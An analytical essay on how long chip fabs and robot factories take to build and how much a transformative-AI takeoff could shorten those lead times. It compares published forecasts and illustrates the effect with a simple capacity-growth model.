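Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, multiply the probabilities of ten conditions to get a 0.4% chance of transformative AGI (artificial general intelligence), meaning AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. One condition is that the world builds enough chip factories and power plants, which they consider 46% likely. They say a new fab takes three to five years to build.

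Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's main evidence is the chip shortage of 2020 to 2023. Carmakers cancelled chip orders when the pandemic began, then could not buy enough chips when car sales recovered. They made about 11 million fewer vehicles in 2021 and lost an estimated $210 billion in revenue. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders call the time the industry takes to resolve shortages the "clearest proof" of how slowly capacity grows. They argue that, with so much money on offer, only the difficulty of making the tools and buildings can explain why chipmakers took at least three years to catch up.

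The shortage is weaker proof than that. The $210 billion was revenue lost by carmakers. A chipmaker could have earned only the price of the missing chips, and only while the shortage lasted. It would also have been building for customers who had just cancelled their orders, and a fab begun in 2021 would still have been under construction when demand for phones and PCs fell the next year. Some of the three years therefore reflects chipmakers' caution. But chipmakers did face long waits for tools in 2022, and the 40 to 45 months estimated for Samsung's Taylor fab, excluding the time it spent waiting, falls well within three to five years. Correcting for waiting would move the estimate toward the lower half of that range but not out of it.

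It might not change their odds much either. If AGI needs 100 million wafers, they calculate that wafer output for AGI must grow 58% a year for 15 years, and they give this a 10% chance. But they count from the roughly 20,000 wafers a year that then went to Nvidia. By their own estimate, the world was making about 2 million leading-edge wafers a year, most of which AI could in theory take from phones and laptops. Adding the required 20 million a year to those 2 million would raise output elevenfold, or about 17% a year. Over 15 years, the exact lead time of each fab matters less than the number of fabs that companies start. Lead time matters much more to a forecast of what happens within five years.

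Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Davidson and Hadshar, estimates how quickly robots could build more robots once AI can direct them. A robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 of work a year pays for itself in about five months. Doubling the number of robots that quickly would mean building factories in weeks, but they now take one to two years, so the note lengthens the doubling time to one or two years. It then shortens it to about one year because AI would replace the human planning and design work included in each robot's price. In a second estimate, based on the output of American manufacturing, the note calls construction time "a small factor", since companies can build ambitious factories in under a year when they try. That is reasonable for car plants, but advanced fabs typically take 28 to 32 months even in East Asia.

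*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, comes closest to making the correction. It assumes that demand is massive and money is not a constraint, and estimates that building a new robot factory in China would take six to nine months instead of the usual 10 to 12. For most Western countries, it estimates two years or more, with no similar reduction for urgency. If demand jumps at the end of 2027, companies spend much of 2028 building factories, so they have only about two years of full-speed production by the end of 2030.

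The Chinese figures imply that urgency shortens construction by about a third, but they don't show how much of this comes from ending waits and how much from extra effort. The saving also may not carry over to chips. SK Hynix, which could sell everything it made, shortened the time to its first cleanroom at Yongin by only about 12%. Denain and Rivière note that the hardest robot parts to scale up are much easier to make than chips and don't need cleanrooms.

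*The AI Industrial Explosion* (Binder 2026) models an economy in which robots and AI do all the work and all output goes into new capital. It uses US data on 398 industries to calculate how fast such an economy could reproduce its factories and machines. With no delays, the economy grows at a rate of 0.79 a year and doubles in under 11 months. If structures take two years to become useful, the rate falls to 0.49 and the doubling time rises to about 17 months.

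In Binder's preferred version, the average lag is six months for structures and one month for equipment. He takes the average lag to be about half the construction time, because builders commit money gradually, so six months corresponds to roughly a year of building. That is at the quick end of the one to two years he gives for most factories, and far too short for an advanced fab. He also assumes that nobody holds anything back, so his model includes no deliberate waiting.

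| Forecast | Time assumed | Treatment of deliberate waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | 3–5 years for a fab | Left in, without comment |
| Forethought | 1–2 years for a factory | Not discussed; haste raises the cost |
| Denain and Rivière | 6–9 months in China, 2 years or more in the West | Partly removed in the Chinese figure |
| Binder | Average lag of 6 months for structures and 1 for equipment | None, by assumption |

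The last three forecasts concern factories in general, so their build times are probably too short for chip fabs. The top of the first range is probably too long.

### How much the lead time matters

A simple model gives a sense of scale. It is an illustration and not a forecast. Suppose that each unit of capacity produces enough every year to build one more unit, that the new unit starts work *L* years later, and that nothing wears out. The units that open today depend on the capacity that existed *L* years ago. If capacity grows steadily at rate *g*, it was smaller then by a factor of e^(−gL), so the growth rate has to satisfy

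*g = e^(−gL)*

Economists have long used equations of this kind. *Optimal Control in Infinite Dimensional Spaces and Economic Modeling* (2025) gives a general version that multiplies the right-hand side by the amount each unit can produce, and it interprets the solution as the fastest growth the economy can reach.

| Lag in years | Growth per year | Doubling time in years | Capacity after 5 years | Capacity after 10 years |
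|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30% | 2.6 | 1× | 6× |
| 3 | 42% | 2.0 | 3× | 16× |
| 1.5 | 62% | 1.4 | 6.5× | 73× |

The last two columns are for a boom that begins with nothing under construction. Cutting the lag from five years to three shortens the doubling time by only about a quarter, because slower building slows compounding in both cases. The effect on the early years is much larger. After five years, capacity has already tripled with a three-year lag, while the first new unit is only just opening with a five-year lag.

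The lead time for Samsung's Taylor fab will be about 55 months if it reaches volume production in early 2027. Excluding time spent waiting, the midpoint of the estimate is about 42 months. Using 42 months as the lag shortens the doubling time from 2.5 years to 2.1. If capacity is flat at the start, it would then reach about 12 times its original level after ten years, instead of seven times.

The assumption of one new unit a year is generous for chips at today's prices. A fab that cost $20 billion and sold $12 billion of wafers a year could pay for at most 0.6 of another fab each year, before subtracting its own running costs. At that rate, the doubling time is 2.6 years with a three-year lag and 3.3 years with a five-year lag. A robot that paid for itself in five months could pay for 2.4 more each year. The equation then gives a doubling time of about nine months with a one-year lag and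 13 months with a two-year lag, close to the estimate Forethought reached by a different method.

#### Two different lags

Fab owners spend most of their money late, on tools, but the model assumes they commit all of it on the first day. Suppose the owner of a fab with a 42-month lead time spends a quarter of the money on the building, evenly over the first 24 months, and the rest on tools over the next nine. On average, each dollar is then spent only about 18 months before the fab reaches volume production. If companies plan their spending this way, the doubling time is about 1.4 years, not the 2.1 years that a 42-month lag would give.

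A pause affects the two measures differently. If the owner leaves the finished shell empty for 12 months, the first chips arrive 12 months later. But the pause lengthens the lead time only for money already spent on the building, so the average lead time per dollar rises by just three months and the doubling time hardly changes.

Deliberate waiting therefore matters a lot when forecasting when the first new fabs will open, but little when forecasting growth over several decades. A delay in using the tools harms long-run growth more, since it idles most of the investment. Binder's figures need adjusting because his model gives structures and other capital roughly equal weight, whereas tools make up most of a fab's cost.

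### Would a takeoff remove the waiting?

The case for removing all demand-driven delay is that a takeoff would supply the committed buyers whose absence causes it. If AI companies contract to buy every chip a fab can make, at prices that cover its costs, the owner does best to order tools immediately, as in the earlier example of a company with an empty shell.

Waiting would also cost owners without contracts more money during a takeoff. In the growth model, the economy's real interest rate equals its growth rate, so a three-year lag would imply an interest rate of about 42% a year. At the 10% rate used in the example, the company needed to be about 90% sure of a good market before it would order tools right away. At 42%, with the fab's possible values unchanged, it would need to be only about 72% sure, so owners would equip their empty shells on much weaker evidence than they want today.

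There is also good evidence that firms can change how fast they build. *K Wasn't Built in a Day* (Fernandes and Rigato, 2025) studied large construction projects in India, where half took more than 2.5 years and a tenth took more than 10. After a banking reform reduced lending to some firms, those firms finished their existing projects sooner than less affected firms did. The reform was unrelated to the condition of the building sites, so the change in pace must have come largely from the firms' own decisions.

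Their explanation is that scarce credit makes a firm more eager for early income, so it hurries projects that are nearly finished and starts fewer new ones. Interest rates would probably rise in a takeoff too. On this evidence, owners would rush to equip finished shells but would need the prospect of much higher profits to start new ones. High chip prices could provide that prospect.

Buyers with no alternative may also accept a poor process, as Samsung's improved foundry prospects suggest. Part of the apparent technical delay would then disappear, because the fab's owner could sell the working chips while its engineers improve the yield. A forecaster should still discount the output for low yield, counting a fab where 55% of chips work as about two-thirds of one where 85% do.

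Competition would add to the pressure. An interview with Binder covers why competition makes restraint unstable, according to Forethought's summary. Binder gives the example of two equally large countries whose capital could grow at a rate of 0.8 a year. If one reinvests everything and the other reinvests half, the first has about twice the second's output after two years. A chipmaker that held back in such a world could lose its market before its next fab opened.

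#### Why some waiting could remain

A chipmaker can sell every chip today without knowing whether buyers will want every chip in four years. A fab begun in the first year of a takeoff would sell most of its chips long afterward. By then, more efficient AI software might need fewer chips, governments might have restricted AI, or rivals might have built too much. In 2025 and 2026, memory makers delayed new buildings and planned to add cleanrooms in stages, even though they had sold out of their most profitable chips. The three large memory makers remained cautious despite competition.

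Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give a 70% chance that people will not derail AGI through regulation, and a 90% chance that early AI systems will not cause a delay. Together these imply a 63% chance of avoiding both. In the example, an owner who shared those odds, and who would face the bad market if either happened, would prefer to wait even at an interest rate of 42%. The odds are guesses and the example is crude, but they show that waiting can make sense even when a boom looks strong.

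Governments or customers can take this risk instead of the owner. During the Second World War, governments bought weapons in enormous quantities and redirected whole industries. Denain and Rivière calculate that growth in American fighter production rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold a year. Across their most comparable cases, sudden demand multiplied the annual growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. Production fell sharply as soon as the wartime demand ended, which is the outcome a private fab owner would fear. Advance payments or government purchase guarantees would be better evidence that owners will stop waiting than high chip prices alone.

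Construction of most plants may also include little waiting that a forecast could remove. Koeva Brooks (2000), in *The Facts About Time*, collected press reports on new plants built by listed companies. Construction took about two years in most industries, the business cycle did not affect how long it took, and only 9% of firms delayed or abandoned their plans. This conflicts with the Indian evidence, perhaps because press reports record announced schedules better than small changes of pace. For fabs, the documented pauses at M15X, P5 and Taylor are more relevant than an average across industries. But the 9% figure is a reason to check that a fab was paused before shortening its lead time.

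#### What buyers cannot speed up

Assured demand would leave some causes of delay in place and make others worse, including the limited supply of the most complex tools. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assume that a large fab needs about 10 EUV machines and report that ASML planned to make around 60 in 2023. That output would equip about six large fabs a year. If chipmakers started 20 at once, most would have to wait for ASML and its suppliers to expand, however much they offered to pay.

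This congestion should be worst at the beginning. Toolmakers fall behind when orders jump, but if they later grow as fast as the fabs they supply, the queue stops lengthening. A forecast of the first few years therefore needs a larger allowance for congestion than a forecast of steady growth decades later. Similarly, Binder says his growth rates apply to an economy that has already shifted toward machinery, metals and construction, which he expects to take the United States several years.

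The other cause is process learning. Engineers raise yield by running wafers, finding the faults and trying again, and each wafer can spend months in an advanced fab. AI could analyze the results much faster, but the engineers would still have to wait for the wafers. A second site also can't start before the company has learned the process at the first, as Samsung's switch to 2nm at Taylor showed. In a takeoff, companies could avoid part of this delay by copying fabs that already work instead of moving to a new node, but they would be making older chips.

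A takeoff would probably remove most of the wait between finishing a fab's shell and installing its tools. The owner would already have paid for everything but the tools, and high chip prices would make each idle month costly. A takeoff would remove less of the wait before groundbreaking, which lead times don't include, because at that point the owner has spent little and the first sales are years away.

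### Choosing a range

A takeoff forecast should start with a technical lead time for the same kind of fab in the same region, measured to the same milestone. Taylor and TSMC's first Arizona fab suggest that an advanced foundry fab in the United States takes about 40 to 45 months from groundbreaking to volume production. M15X and Yongin suggest 27 to 33 months for a South Korean memory fab, though the 33-month figure covers only the time to the first production wafers.

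Fabs whose buildings already exist need a separate lead time estimate, measured from the decision to equip the building to the first output. At Taylor, this took about 17 months. A forecast for the first two years of a takeoff depends almost entirely on the number of these buildings, so counting them would be more useful than refining the lead time for fabs that nobody has started.

The next step is to add time for congestion. Judging from 2022, this could be anything from nothing to about a year, depending on how early the owner orders its tools. A forecaster should use the upper half of that range if many companies start fabs at once, and the lower half if they start gradually. A lead time observed during a boom already includes some congestion, so adding a full year to Yongin's figure would count part of that delay twice.

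| New fab | Technical lead time | With up to a year of congestion | Capacity after 5 years in the illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced foundry fab, United States | 40–45 months | 40–57 months | 1.3–2.7× |
| Memory fab, South Korea | 27–33 months | 27–45 months | 2.3–3.9× |

The top of the American range is slightly longer than the 55 months expected for Taylor, including its time spent waiting. Severe congestion could therefore cancel the whole gain from assured demand. A forecast that used 55 months would be near the pessimistic end of the plausible range, and with little congestion it would be more than a year too long.

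Whether the range should include any waiting depends on who bears the risk. If buyers have paid in advance or a government has guaranteed the purchases, the allowance for waiting can be zero. Otherwise the upper end should include some, and Taylor's 10 to 15 months is a reasonable maximum for a fab without an anchor customer. A forecast should not add this maximum to a full year of congestion, because the tool queue is longest when most owners have stopped waiting.

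Any gain from automation belongs in a separate scenario because the technology may not arrive, whereas the correction for waiting is about how to interpret past data. Binder suggests that robot crews working around the clock could put up factory buildings in three to six months. Using that figure as the "technical" lead time would assume a large part of the takeoff that the forecast is meant to test.

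Automating one stage may also shorten the lead time less than expected. For example, a fab might need 24 months for construction, nine to install and qualify its tools, and nine for the ramp, for a total of 42. Robots that halve the construction time would cut the total to 30 months, a 29% reduction, but only if the tools arrive by month 12. If the owner orders them at groundbreaking and they take 24 months to arrive, as some did in 2022, the building stands empty for a year and the fab still takes 42 months.
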